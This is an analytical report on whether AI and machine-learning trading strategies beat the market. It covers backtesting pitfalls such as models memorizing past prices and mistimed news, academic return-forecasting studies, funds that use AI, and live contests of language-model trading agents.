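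| | Discovery (Jan 2024–Aug 2025) | Validation (Aug 2025–Feb 2026) | Holdout (Feb–Aug 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Net profit per trade, as a share of the maximum payout | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
| Sharpe ratio after costs | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

The rule still made a little money in the holdout and passed eight of the nine checks, but it lost money in one half of the period, and the system rejected it. The holdout lasted only six months, and over that short a period a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 would score 0.26 or less about 11% of the time, so the rule may have had some real edge. Still, the holdout score is the fairest estimate of the three because it is the only one that played no part in choosing the rule. A long search can also turn up a detail like the restriction to Mondays and Tuesdays by luck.

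Of about two dozen campaigns, two produced findings that met the standards Zhang had set in advance, and Zhang presents neither as a trading strategy. The safeguards also let some errors through. In a search through 232 simple rules for exchange-traded funds, four passed the discovery stage, some buying after a 20-day fall and others after a 20-day rise. Two opposite signals can't both be informative, so the rules passed because prices rose during those years. An overnight options trade reached a Sharpe ratio of 2.27 in validation, but 56% of its profit came from the market's movement. Both are cases of mistaking beta for alpha, and Zhang later added a check for this.

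Corrections for luck also don't catch look-ahead. Gencay planted a strategy that used future prices, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio and the test for backtest overfitting. Such a strategy does well in every part of the data, so it doesn't look like a fluke. The system therefore has to keep future information away from the model, and Gencay did this by letting the models choose only from a list of approved ingredients. That works for prices and news, but it can't remove what a model has already learned in training.

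### Models that remember the test period

A language model trained on text from 2023 has been trained on reports that Nvidia's shares soared that year. If it buys Nvidia in a backtest of 2023, the profit may come from having memorized the outcome, which is impossible in live trading.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured how much models remember. Wang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna no market data and asked it how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a margin of error that includes zero.

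For comparison, the same model's scores for the tone of news headlines had a correlation of only 0.021 with the next day's returns. A trader who could really forecast with a correlation of 0.69 would soon be extremely rich. Other models recalled less, with 2022 correlations of 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model. Earlier studies that Wang cites also found that models recall economic and market data from before their cutoffs, and that this affects their decisions when they are asked to act as of a past date.

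A common remedy is to hide the companies' names. A system called BlindTrade replaces stock tickers with aliases, and a benchmark called KTD-Fin masks the identities of Chinese stocks. Wang also replaced dates with day numbers, restated every price relative to a starting value of 100, and masked well-known people and products in the headlines, because a headline about a new iPhone would identify Apple.

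Wang then compared 43 pairs of simulations that differed only in whether the agent saw real names. With names, returns were 1.3 percentage points higher on average, but so were the agents' betas, by 0.21. The agents held more stock but did not choose better stocks. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no more accurate with names than without them, although the model clearly remembered the period.

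So memory can be strong without helping a trading agent. But the 43 pairs included simulations of 2026, much of which came after the models' cutoffs, where memory could not have helped. Wang also warns that an agent might use its memory if asked different questions. Testing only on data from after the cutoff avoids the problem but leaves little data. With six months of returns, a strategy needs an information ratio of 2.8 to reach a t-statistic of 2.

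### News that arrives too early

Language models can read, so many AI trading strategies use news. This exposes them to a timing error that can turn a losing strategy into a profitable one. Suppose a company's shares close at $100 at 16:00, and the company reports excellent results at 16:05:

1. The news database labels the headline with that day's date.
2. The price database has one row per day, with the closing price of $100.
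3. The researcher matches headlines to prices by date, which puts the headline on the same row as the $100 close.
4. The simulated strategy reads the good news and buys at $100, although that price was set five minutes before the news came out.
5. Other investors react overnight, the shares open at $103 the next morning, and they close at $102.90.
6. The backtest records a gain of 2.9%.

A real trader who acted at the next open would have paid $103 and lost about 0.1%.

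Wang measured the effect by testing a simple trading rule on data from 2026. The rule was to buy a stock for one day after a headline reported that the company had beaten estimates or raised its outlook, and to sell it short after a miss or a cut.

| Average profit per trade | Headlines matched by calendar date | Headlines replayed by publication time |
|---|---|---|
| All trades (444 and 458) | 32.0 bp | −6.7 bp |
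| The 178 headlines published after the close | 103.0 bp | −8.3 bp |

The evening headlines account for more than the total profit in the calendar-date version. If each evening headline produced one trade, the other 266 trades lost an average of about 16 basis points.

The same error makes news in general look more predictive than it is. When Wang matched headlines by date and measured from the close, stocks appeared to trail the market by 0.79% the day after bad earnings news. The gap was only 0.08%, indistinguishable from zero, when measured from the next open. About 39% of headlines with new earnings information came out after the market had closed, so a large part of the reaction was over before the next open.

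Anyone who tests a news strategy can make this mistake, with or without AI, and it is easy to miss. Wang built a check that replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then tests whether this changes anything the agent saw up to that day. In the 2026 simulations, the check missed three of four kinds of planted error because the agent made no decisions on the chosen days. One of these errors was a four-hour time-zone mistake. Once Wang moved the check to decision days, it caught all 48 planted errors across the three periods.

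### Published agents on a longer test

Many language-model trading agents seemed to beat the market in the papers that introduced them. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists nine such systems, none with a reported test longer than two years. FinMem, an agent that stores and retrieves summaries of past events, was tested on five stocks for six months, and FinAgent, which also uses charts and other tools, on six stocks for the same length of time. The stocks included Tesla and Amazon, which were by then widely known to be great successes.

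To retest these two agents, Li and colleagues built a system called FINSABER. They began with four of the original stocks in one of the original periods, October 2022 to April 2023, and obtained these Sharpe ratios:

| | FinMem, as published | FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o | FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o mini | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2.68 | 0.40 | 0.93 | −0.34 |
| Netflix | 2.02 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 1.33 |
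| Amazon | 0.23 | −0.97 | 0.30 | −0.46 |
| Microsoft | 1.44 | 0.79 | −0.55 | 0.97 |

The published studies left out details such as trading costs, so the reruns could not match them exactly. The results also depended heavily on the choice of language model, and extending the period by two months changed them substantially. With only six months of data, most of these differences could be luck.

The longer test ran from 2004 to 2024. To avoid picking winners in hindsight, Li and colleagues used fixed rules to choose stocks from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at each date, including those that later left the stock market. One rule picked five companies at random, and another picked stocks that had recently done well. Each rule picked between 63 and 91 different stocks across the periods, and together the rules picked more than 100.

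| Average per stock | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random stocks, return per year | 6.7% | −0.1% | 4.5% |
| Random stocks, Sharpe ratio | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| Recent winners, return per year | 9.9% | 3.6% | 14.0% |
| Recent winners, Sharpe ratio | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

In Li and colleagues' paired tests, buy and hold did significantly better than both FinAgent and FinMem. In years when the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, buy and hold had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem, because the agents were too cautious. The agents also did worse than buy and hold when the index fell by at least 20%, but that probably happened only in 2008, so it is weak evidence of how they handle a crash. FinMem traded far too much, and its commissions relative to its trading were five to nine times FinAgent's.

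The agents did poorly even though their models' training data covered most of these 20 years, which should have helped them. But the test included only two agents, running on models such as GPT-4o that are now far behind the best, and newer models may trade differently.

FinAgent's 14% a year on recent winners is the best result for either agent. Its Sharpe ratio looks poor because it is an average of many ratios, one per stock and period. Dividing the average return above the risk-free rate by the average volatility gives about 0.36 for FinAgent and 0.18 for buy and hold, so a few very large gains probably produced much of the return. FinAgent's alpha on these stocks was 6.6% a year, with a standard error of about 7 points, so it could be luck. The regression adjusted only for the market, and the stocks were chosen for their recent gains, so some of the 6.6% may be the momentum return that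 Carhart found behind most winning mutual funds.

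## What have machine-learning signals and AI-using funds earned?

The failure of two agents in a long test doesn't rule out AI finding an edge. Studies in which a model only forecasts returns or scores news, and fixed rules determine the trades, provide better evidence. Several of these studies avoided the worst backtesting errors and still reported very large returns.

### Forecasting returns from 900 signals

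Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, compared machine learning with the regressions economists usually use to forecast stock returns. Their data cover nearly 30,000 stocks from 1957 to 2016. They gave the models more than 900 inputs, made up of 94 characteristics of each stock, combinations of each characteristic with eight measures of the wider economy, and 74 industry labels.

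A regression on only size, value and momentum explained 0.16% of the variation in monthly returns in data it had not seen. A regression on all 900 inputs did worse than making no forecast, because it fitted noise. Decision trees and neural networks explained between 0.33% and 0.40%. Most of the gain came from combinations of characteristics. For example, a fall last month might predict a rebound in small, volatile stocks but nothing in large ones. An ordinary regression misses this unless someone adds the combination, because it gives last month's return the same weight in every stock.

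Explaining 0.4% of the variation sounds useless. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 between forecast and outcome. If a typical stock's monthly return has a standard deviation of 15%, forecasts this accurate would differ between stocks by about one percentage point. That is tiny next to a single stock's noise, but much of the noise cancels out in a portfolio of hundreds of stocks. Gu and colleagues bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts, sold short the tenth with the lowest, and obtained these Sharpe ratios:

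| | Three-characteristic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Value-weighted | 0.61 | 1.35 |
| Equal-weighted | 0.83 | 2.45 |

Luck is a poor explanation for these numbers, since ten years at a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 would give a t-statistic of 4.3. The value-weighted result also can't come mainly from microcaps. That result is the best academic evidence that a machine can combine public signals better than older methods do.

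It is less clear whether a trader could have kept the profit. The most useful inputs included short-term reversal, which Novy-Marx and Velikov found costs far more to trade than it earns. The choice of inputs also involved some hindsight. The models learned their weights only from past data, but economists had chosen many of the 94 characteristics because they had already worked during the same decades. Better ways of combining signals still help, but the signals themselves have weakened, because anomalies among larger companies have earned very little since 2005.

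### Headlines scored by ChatGPT

Language models brought a new kind of signal. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of many thousands of headlines was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. The headlines covered 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. The version they used was trained on text up to September 2021, so its training data did not include the outcomes.

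For news that came out overnight, the strategy worked as follows:

1. Score every headline as 1 (good), 0 (neutral) or −1 (bad).
2. At the next market opening, buy the stocks with good news and sell short those with bad news.
3. Close all the positions at the end of that day, and start again the next morning.

Buying at the opening avoids the timing error that made trading on Wang's evening headlines look profitable. GPT-4's scores matched the direction of the first price jump on 93% of days, but the jump was over by the opening, so nobody could trade on it. The strategy profited from the further drift in the same direction, averaging 34 basis points a day before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.97.

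It also replaced almost its whole portfolio on both sides every day, a turnover of about 190%. Each basis point of cost per round trip (a purchase and a sale) therefore takes about 1.9 basis points a day from the return:

| Cost per round trip | Average return per day after costs | Cumulative return over the 32 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bp | 34 bp | about 700% |
| 5 bp | 24 bp | over 300% |
| 10 bp | 15 bp | over 100% |
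| 20 bp | −4 bp | a loss |

The strategy breaks even when trading costs are about 18 basis points. Lopez-Lira and Tang write that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could use it. Most others would struggle because the drift is strongest where trading is expensive. Among larger companies, stocks with good news beat those with bad news by about 0.17 percentage points the next day, while among small companies the gap was almost a full point. The short side held about 20 stocks on an average day, so a trader who sold $100 million short would have needed $5 million of each, a large position in a small company. Even without tiny stocks and those priced at $5 or less, the strategy returned more than 300% before costs.

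How well GPT-4's scores predicted price movements also depended on the type of news. Prices adjusted at once to earnings reports and clinical trial results, and the scores predicted no further movement. The scores did predict drift after less prominent news, such as insiders' share trades (26 basis points) and presentations at healthcare conferences (34 basis points). This may be why Wang's rule, which traded on earnings headlines, lost money in 2026.

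Larger models did better, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and negative ratios for the simplest models, such as GPT-1 and GPT-2. But the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell as language models spread, from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Today's models may therefore not earn more, even though they are far stronger than GPT-4.

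Lopez-Lira and Tang call this decline suggestive, which seems right. A Sharpe ratio measured over three months has a standard error of about 2, so the 6.54 is very rough. A straight line fitted to the four ratios, with more weight on the longer periods, falls by about 1.8 a year, with a t-statistic of about 2. The decline fits the theory of Grossman and Stiglitz, in which cheaper research attracts more traders and shrinks the reward, but the data can't show that AI adoption caused it. Lopez-Lira thinks the basic version has probably stopped working, according to i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*. The same article reports that the strategy survived trading costs of 25 basis points, which no longer matches the October 2025 version of the paper.

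### The AI analyst

Ed deHaan of Stanford and three colleagues, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh, simulated an "AI analyst" that adjusted the portfolios of 3,337 US stock mutual funds from 1990 to 2020. It beat 93% of the managers over their funds' lifetimes, according to Fortune (2025). The managers earned an average alpha of $2.8 million a quarter, and the adjustments added $17.1 million to that (Walsh (2025), in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*).

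The AI was a random forest, a model that averages the forecasts of many decision trees. It used 170 public inputs, including company accounts, analysts' forecasts and interest rates, and the researchers retrained it every year on all the data up to that point. Each quarter it sorted stocks into ten groups by expected performance and swapped a fund's weaker holdings for similar stocks with better forecasts. It could move money from especially bad holdings into an index fund, but had to keep the fund's risk level and number of stocks roughly the same. At the end of each quarter, the simulation restored the manager's actual holdings. CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025) adds that the researchers measured each fund against a portfolio of stocks with similar characteristics, so a tilt toward small or cheap stocks should not count as alpha.

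The AI's gain of $17.1 million a quarter, or about $68 million a year, is easier to judge as a share of the fund's assets. Fees averaged $3.6 million a quarter. If they were about 1.2% of assets a year, the average fund held about $1.2 billion, and the AI's gain was about 5.7% of assets a year. Hardly any real manager has an alpha that large, and deHaan's team was suspicious enough to spend a year looking for a mistake.

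Trading costs would reduce the gain but probably not eliminate it. The AI changed about half of the holdings every quarter, or 200% a year. If the $17.1 million is before costs, a cost of 1% per round trip would cut the 5.7-point gain by two points, and a cost of about 2.9% would eliminate it. Some of the trades could have cost that much, because the model relied mostly on simple inputs such as company size and trading volume, which suggests that many of its picks were small or thinly traded stocks. A $1.2 billion fund would also have had to buy about $600 million of stock each quarter.

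The bigger problem is that the simulation gave one fund at a time a tool that no competitor had. If 1,000 of these funds had operated at once and each had earned an extra $68 million a year, other investors would have had to lose $68 billion a year to them. According to Walsh, Noh accepts that most of the edge would vanish if all investors had the same tool. Managers in 1990 also couldn't have used a random forest, a method that dates from 2001. Walsh notes that investment firms could have done similar work by hiring enough analysts, but at high cost. The researchers treat the $17.1 million as an estimate of what it cost managers to process public information, not as a forecast of what AI will earn. On that reading, the study shows that investors could earn a large reward for research up to 2020, and the reward should be smaller now that the research is cheap.

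### A crowd of 100 investors

In a newer study, Steven Edwards found a significant alpha in a portfolio picked by a language model and explained why it probably wasn't skill. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) presents the work. Edwards wrote descriptions of 100 imaginary investors with different philosophies, such as value, growth, momentum and contrarian, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o play each of them. Each one picked 50 US stocks, and the portfolio held the 50 picked most often out of the 1,059 different stocks named.

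The test covered 561 trading days from January 2024, after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The portfolio, weighted by company size, returned 29.5% a year, compared with 15.3% for an S&P 500 fund. A regression on six factors (the market, size, value, profitability, investment and momentum) left an alpha of 9.65% a year with a t-statistic of 3.27. That t-statistic would pass even the threshold of 3 that Harvey, Liu and Zhu recommend, after little more than two years. It implies an information ratio of about 2.2, more than double the "exceptional" level on Kidd's textbook scale.

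Edwards found that all 50 stocks were in the S&P 500. When Edwards asked GPT-4o for stocks with no persona, 92% of the portfolio was the same, and 25 personas were enough to reproduce 88% of it. So the 100 personas behaved much like a single investor, one that favored the companies the media write about most. In early 2024 these were the giant technology companies, whose shares then rose enormously on enthusiasm about AI.

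The six factors don't remove this effect because none of them measures how much AI enthusiasm is in a stock's price. Suppose a portfolio holds 40 percentage points more than the index does in a group of technology stocks, and the group beats the rest of the index by 24 points a year. The portfolio then beats the index by 0.40 × 24 = 9.6 points. If the factors don't capture the group's rise, the regression reports the 9.6 points as alpha. The high t-statistic means the group's rise was large compared with its daily ups and downs. It does not mean the model made 50 good choices, because the 50 stocks were largely one bet.

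A fund of the 50 largest US companies, or one that tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100, would have been a fairer benchmark. The 561 days also ended around March 2026, so they don't include the fall in AI-related stocks in October. QuantPedia calls the outperformance an artifact of the period. Edwards makes the better judgment that this is the most likely explanation, but that one market cycle can't rule out useful information in the model's training data. A seller could have accurately quoted the 9.65% and the t-statistic without mentioning any of these caveats.

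### Funds that have adopted AI

Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, estimated how much each investment firm relied on generative AI and checked the estimates against a survey of managers. They found that after ChatGPT's launch in 2022, hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2% to 4% a year higher than those that did not. They found no such gain for other kinds of funds.

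Their test compares the change in adopters' alpha with the change in other hedge funds' alpha. If adopters' alpha rose from 1% to 4% after the launch while other funds' alpha stayed at 1%, the estimated effect would be 3 points. This removes any advantage that the adopters already had, but not one that appeared at the same time for a different reason. Funds that were quick to use ChatGPT may also have been quick to buy shares in AI companies, which did well in those years. Sheng and colleagues trace the gain to funds with AI talent and to ChatGPT's strength at analyzing single companies, which makes it less likely that AI stocks alone explain the gain. Even the low end of the range is large for a group of professionals, though the period is under three years.

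Yiming Zhang (2024), in *Do Mutual Funds Benefit from the Adoption of AI Technology?*, measured adoption by hiring. Mutual funds that recruited more people with AI skills did better than funds that recruited none, by choosing stocks and not by timing the market. They favored companies with a lot of available information, and those stocks produced much of the gain. The study that found only hedge funds benefit measured something different, since firms were hiring AI specialists long before ChatGPT, so the two findings may not conflict. The hiring comparison is also weak evidence that AI caused the better performance, because a successful fund company can afford more specialists, and the success may have come first.

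The hedge fund firm Bridgewater has a fund that comes closer to a direct test. Its AIA Labs is building an "artificial investor" meant to match or exceed experts at everything investors do, according to Bridgewater's *AIA Labs*. Institutional Investor (2026) reports that the AIA Labs fund gained 11% in 2025. The average hedge fund gained about 12.6% that year, and Bridgewater's Pure Alpha gained 34%. The S&P 500 returned 17.9%, but it is the wrong benchmark for a fund that trades currencies, bonds and commodities as well as stocks.

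The AI fund returned much less than Pure Alpha, but the gap is weak evidence of a difference in skill. The funds' full names are AIA Labs 15 and Pure Alpha 18 Percent, and if those numbers are target volatilities, the Sharpe ratios for the year were roughly (11 − 4) / 15 = 0.5 and (34 − 4) / 18 = 1.7, with cash at 4%. Luck alone gives a one-year Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1, so a gap of 1.2 could easily be chance. Pure Alpha gained another 18.4% in the first nine months of 2026 (Hedgeweek, *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds*, 2026), but it had a long weak stretch before 2025, which shows how little one or two years reveal about a fund. If the AI fund has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and all of it is alpha, it will need about 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

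### Improving one part of a strategy

Some firms claim only that a language model improves one input to a strategy they already run. The asset manager Quoniam has traded on the tone of financial news for some time. It now uses language models to score more than 1.5 million articles a day for signals on stock indexes, bonds and currencies, according to Trader TV. Lipsky (2026), in *How Quoniam boosted its sentiment strategy by adding an LLM*, reports that the upgraded system bases its scores on the forward-looking parts of the news, which tend to be more informative.

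Quoniam used language models to judge whether central banks' speeches, press conferences and minutes pointed to higher or lower interest rates, then simulated trading government bond futures in six countries on those judgments. From January 2011 to April 2025, the simulated strategy earned 4.4% a year, against 2.7% for a version that used traditional machine learning (Financial Investigator's *AI and quant investing* (2025)).

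A comparison like this can be easier to test than a claim to beat the market, because both versions trade the same futures on the same speeches, so chance affects their returns in similar ways. An advantage of 1.7 points a year over 14 years has a t-statistic of about 2.1 if the difference between their returns has an annual volatility of 3%, and about 1.1 if the volatility is 6%. But the figures come from Quoniam's own backtest, and a recent language model's training text probably covers what central banks did after most of these speeches, so some of the advantage may come from memorized outcomes.

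Anic, Barbon and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence for stocks in *ChatGPT in Systematic Investing*. They started with a momentum strategy for S&P 500 companies. Whenever a stock was about to enter the portfolio, they asked ChatGPT whether recent news suggested that its rise would continue, and they used the answers to choose and weight the stocks. The strategy had a higher Sharpe ratio with ChatGPT's answers than without them.

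Gains of this kind are plausible, since the models clearly analyze text better than the word-counting methods they replace, but they are modest by the time they reach an investor. If a signal's annual return improves by 1.7 points and the signal drives a tenth of a fund's positions, the fund gains 0.17 points a year, which its fee could easily cancel out.

### Situational Awareness

The best-known fund associated with AI had a far more dramatic record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness* in 2024. It argued that AI would match human abilities much sooner than most people expected and that this would require far more chips, data centers and power. He then started a hedge fund of the same name to invest on that view, reportedly with about $225 million from backers including Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison.

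In *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude*, Duprey (2026) reports cumulative gains of more than 1,000%. The fund borrowed heavily to get them, holding up to four dollars of assets for each dollar of its own. Three-quarters of its stock portfolio was in the computing-power rental company CoreWeave, the memory-chip maker SanDisk, and the data-center operator IREN.

Leverage of this size leaves very little room for error. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money, borrows $300, and buys $400 of stock. If the stock falls 10%, to $360, the fund's own money shrinks to $60. The fund now holds six times its own money in stock instead of four, and its lenders can issue a margin call, a demand for more cash or a smaller loan. To get back to four times, the fund must sell $120 of stock into a falling market. If it sold nothing, a total fall of 25% would leave it with nothing. The shares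 of two other AI suppliers, Nebius and SK hynix, fell between about 27% and 51% in one month, although both companies were reporting enormous growth.

AI stocks fell in July 2026, and banks issued margin calls. Situational Awareness came close to collapse and sold much of its stock portfolio to Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund firm, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026) reports that the sale covered all of the fund's public stocks, and that its assets dropped from a peak of $45 billion to about $10 billion, mostly in private investments. That 78% drop is larger than the fund's 65% loss, so withdrawals or borrowed money may account for part of it.

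The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, so it must have gained about 440% in the first half (5.39 × 0.35 = 1.885). An investor who joined at the beginning of July had lost 65%. If the 1,000% gain was measured at the peak, an investor who had been in the fund from the beginning would still have had almost four times the original stake.

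Those gains can't be read as alpha without a suitable benchmark. Suppose that in one year cash pays 4%, the market returns 15%, and AI stocks as a group, with a beta of 1.5, return 100%. A fund that borrows an amount equal to its own capital at 5% and invests everything in the whole group returns 2 × 100 − 5 = 195%. Its beta is 3, so its market exposure accounts for a return of 4 + 3 × 11 = 37%, and a regression on the market would show an alpha of 158%. Measured against the same AI stocks with the same borrowing, its alpha is zero.

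Aschenbrenner chose the group early and in public, and that forecast may have taken real insight. But nearly every position depended on it, so the fund's record is closer to one bet than to hundreds, and that bet was still open. The fund went back to public markets in September. At the end of the month it held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian AI cloud company whose shares fell 58% in October and a further 11% in November. The filing doesn't show whether the fund kept its stake, but if it kept all of it, it lost about $275 million. After the July losses, Aschenbrenner told investors that the firm would put more weight on avoiding catastrophic losses.

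The fund used Anthropic's Claude for research to help pick stocks, spending about $23 million a year on it at the end of October and about $18 million a year by late November. Either amount is about 0.2% of $10 billion, which is small beside a typical hedge fund's fees. Anthropic was also the fund's largest private investment before the company's stock market listing. People chose the theme, the borrowing and the size of the positions, and those choices explain both the gains and the collapse. Without a record of the trades Claude suggested, or a similar fund that didn't use it, the results can't show whether its research added anything.

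## Do language-model agents beat the market when they trade on their own?

In the strategies and funds that have earned money with AI, fixed rules or people did the trading. A language-model trading agent decides for itself what to buy, how much and when to sell. Since late 2025, researchers and start-ups have run many such agents on live prices, sometimes with real money, and have tested others on replays of past markets. Most lost money or trailed a simple benchmark, and the winners' gains came largely from rising markets.

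### How a trading agent works

A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs ordinary software that supplies data and places orders. In rta-bench-1, the benchmark that Wang built, one decision goes like this:

1. After the market closes, the software writes a prompt. It lists the account's cash and positions, the state of the market, and recent returns, technical indicators and up to three headlines for each of 56 stocks.
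2. The model replies with orders in a fixed format, such as "buy this stock until it makes up 10% of the portfolio", and a short reason for each. An empty list means that it keeps what it has.
3. The software discards impossible orders, such as one for a stock that doesn't exist.
4. The remaining orders fill at the next morning's opening price, and the software deducts trading costs.
5. Five trading days later, the process starts again.

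The model doesn't change between decisions, so it can learn from a loss only if the software puts that loss in a later prompt. Some more elaborate agents search for information with tools or keep notes on earlier trades, and some divide the work among several copies of the model, acting as a manager, a news reader and a critic.

An agent trading live can't use future data or memorized outcomes, but each day happens only once, so the records are short. Researchers can replay long periods of past markets repeatedly, but they have to keep the agent from using information about what happened next. Published papers rarely manage this. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 of them and found none that fully dealt with timing, model memory or trading costs.

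### Alpha Arena and other live contests

The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 launched on October 18, 2025. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each and let them trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days without human help. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models saw current and past prices, trading volume and technical indicators.

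Four of the six models lost heavily. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which cites Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231, DeepSeek with $10,489, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $5,799, Gemini 2.5 Pro with $5,445, Grok 4 with $4,208 and GPT-5 with $4,126. Together, the six accounts lost 30% of their money. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* also gives Qwen a gain of about 22%, but it cites the organizers for a GPT-5 loss of more than 62%, whereas ForkLog's balance implies 59%.

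Qwen's win is weak evidence of skill. If the coins move 3% on a typical day and a model's positions are three times the size of its account, the account moves about 9% a day, or 37% over 17 days. The best of six traders with no skill and independent bets would then gain almost 50% on average, more than twice what Qwen gained.

Nof1 later ran a round on US technology stocks, with eight models in four two-week contests and $10,000 per model in each. The rules varied, so that in one contest the models had to trade defensively and in another they could see how their rivals were doing. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of their combined $320,000, according to a Bloomberg story republished by ThinkAdvisor.

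Overtrading probably explains part of this. The best result came from Grok 4.20, which made 158 trades in the contest where it could see its rivals. Qwen made 1,418 trades with the same prompt. If each trade was worth $2,000 and cost 5 basis points, or $1, Qwen would have paid 14% of its starting money in costs and Grok less than 2%. The models also took different approaches under identical instructions. Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini was willing to bet on falling ones, and Qwen borrowed heavily.

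Other contests had similar results. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, counted 11 trading arenas for AI models. At least one model made money in every arena, but the median model made money in only two. A profitable model in every arena is weak evidence of skill. If each of eight models independently had a 30% chance of a profit by luck, at least one would make money 94% of the time.

Language models have done better in one contest with an easier task. Intelligent Alpha, which runs a fund that uses language models, tests ten models on company earnings. ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025. But if estimates rose for 65% of the companies that quarter, a program that always answered "up" would have been right almost as often. Even a correct forecast earns nothing if the share price already reflects it.

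### Thousands of agents with users' money

Contests between a few models produce only a few results. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two much larger groups of agents run by their own company. In the first, agents that all used the same Qwen model traded 12 memecoins, coins based on jokes with no business behind them, through 3,505 accounts that users had funded with real cryptocurrency. After 21 days in February and March 2026, the median account had 49% of its money left, and 16.2% of accounts had made a profit.

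Those rules would have hurt any trader. Each swap cost 2.3%, so buying a coin and selling it at the same price lost about 4.5%, and the organizers periodically eliminated the weakest coin. Users withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited, which is hard to reconcile with a median loss of half. Perhaps small accounts did much worse than large ones, or users withdrew much of the money before the agents traded it.

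Agents with the same model can also make similar trades. For example, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within one hour on March 1, an extreme case of a crowded trade.

The second group is a fairer test, since its fees were low and the agents traded about 100 different contracts. These were perpetual futures, which let a trader bet on the price of a coin or another asset with borrowed money. Users created more than 500 agents between June and August 2026, and most traded at live prices with $10,000 of pretend money. Barton and colleagues compared them with small traders on the same exchange:

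| Period ending August 15, 2026 | Agents | Human-run small accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Trades that made money (four days) | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per trade (four days) | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts with a profit (one week) | 15% | 53% |

The comparison covers only a few days, and the small accounts came from the exchange's leaderboard, so they may be better than average, and some may be run by software. But the agents also lost money over a longer period. From June 8 to July 26 they lost $217,000 in total, and they would have lost $148,000 even without fees. The simulation also understated trading costs, because it ignored slippage, the worse price that a real order often gets.

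Two habits account for many of the losses. The agents typically traded with five times their own money, however risky the asset. At that leverage, a typical daily move changes the position's value by about 7.5% for the least volatile sixth of trades and by about 43% for the most volatile sixth. The median trade lost 0.11% in the least volatile group and 0.98% in the most volatile. The agents also held winning trades too long. About 43% of their positions were at least 3% ahead at some point in the first day, and about half of those ended in a loss.

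The surrounding software influenced the agents' choices at least as much as their reasoning did. The screen listed the three coins that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three with the most trading. These nine coins made up 46.5% of the agents' purchases and short sales, compared with the 8.9% expected if the agents had chosen at random. Agents picked the third-ranked gainer, which was on the list, about 1.75 times as often as the fourth-ranked one, which was not, even though the two had performed almost equally well.

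### Gains in a rising market

In other tests, most agents made money. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LIVEMACE*, had five models trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 US stocks with pretend money for 30 days from April 13, 2026. Each model traded in up to five versions: a basic agent and versions with more tools, a memory, a set of trading rules or a team of agents. These are their returns in percent:

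| | Basic | More tools | Memory | Rules | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.1 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | −2.1 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 3.1 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | – | 2.1 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.8 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

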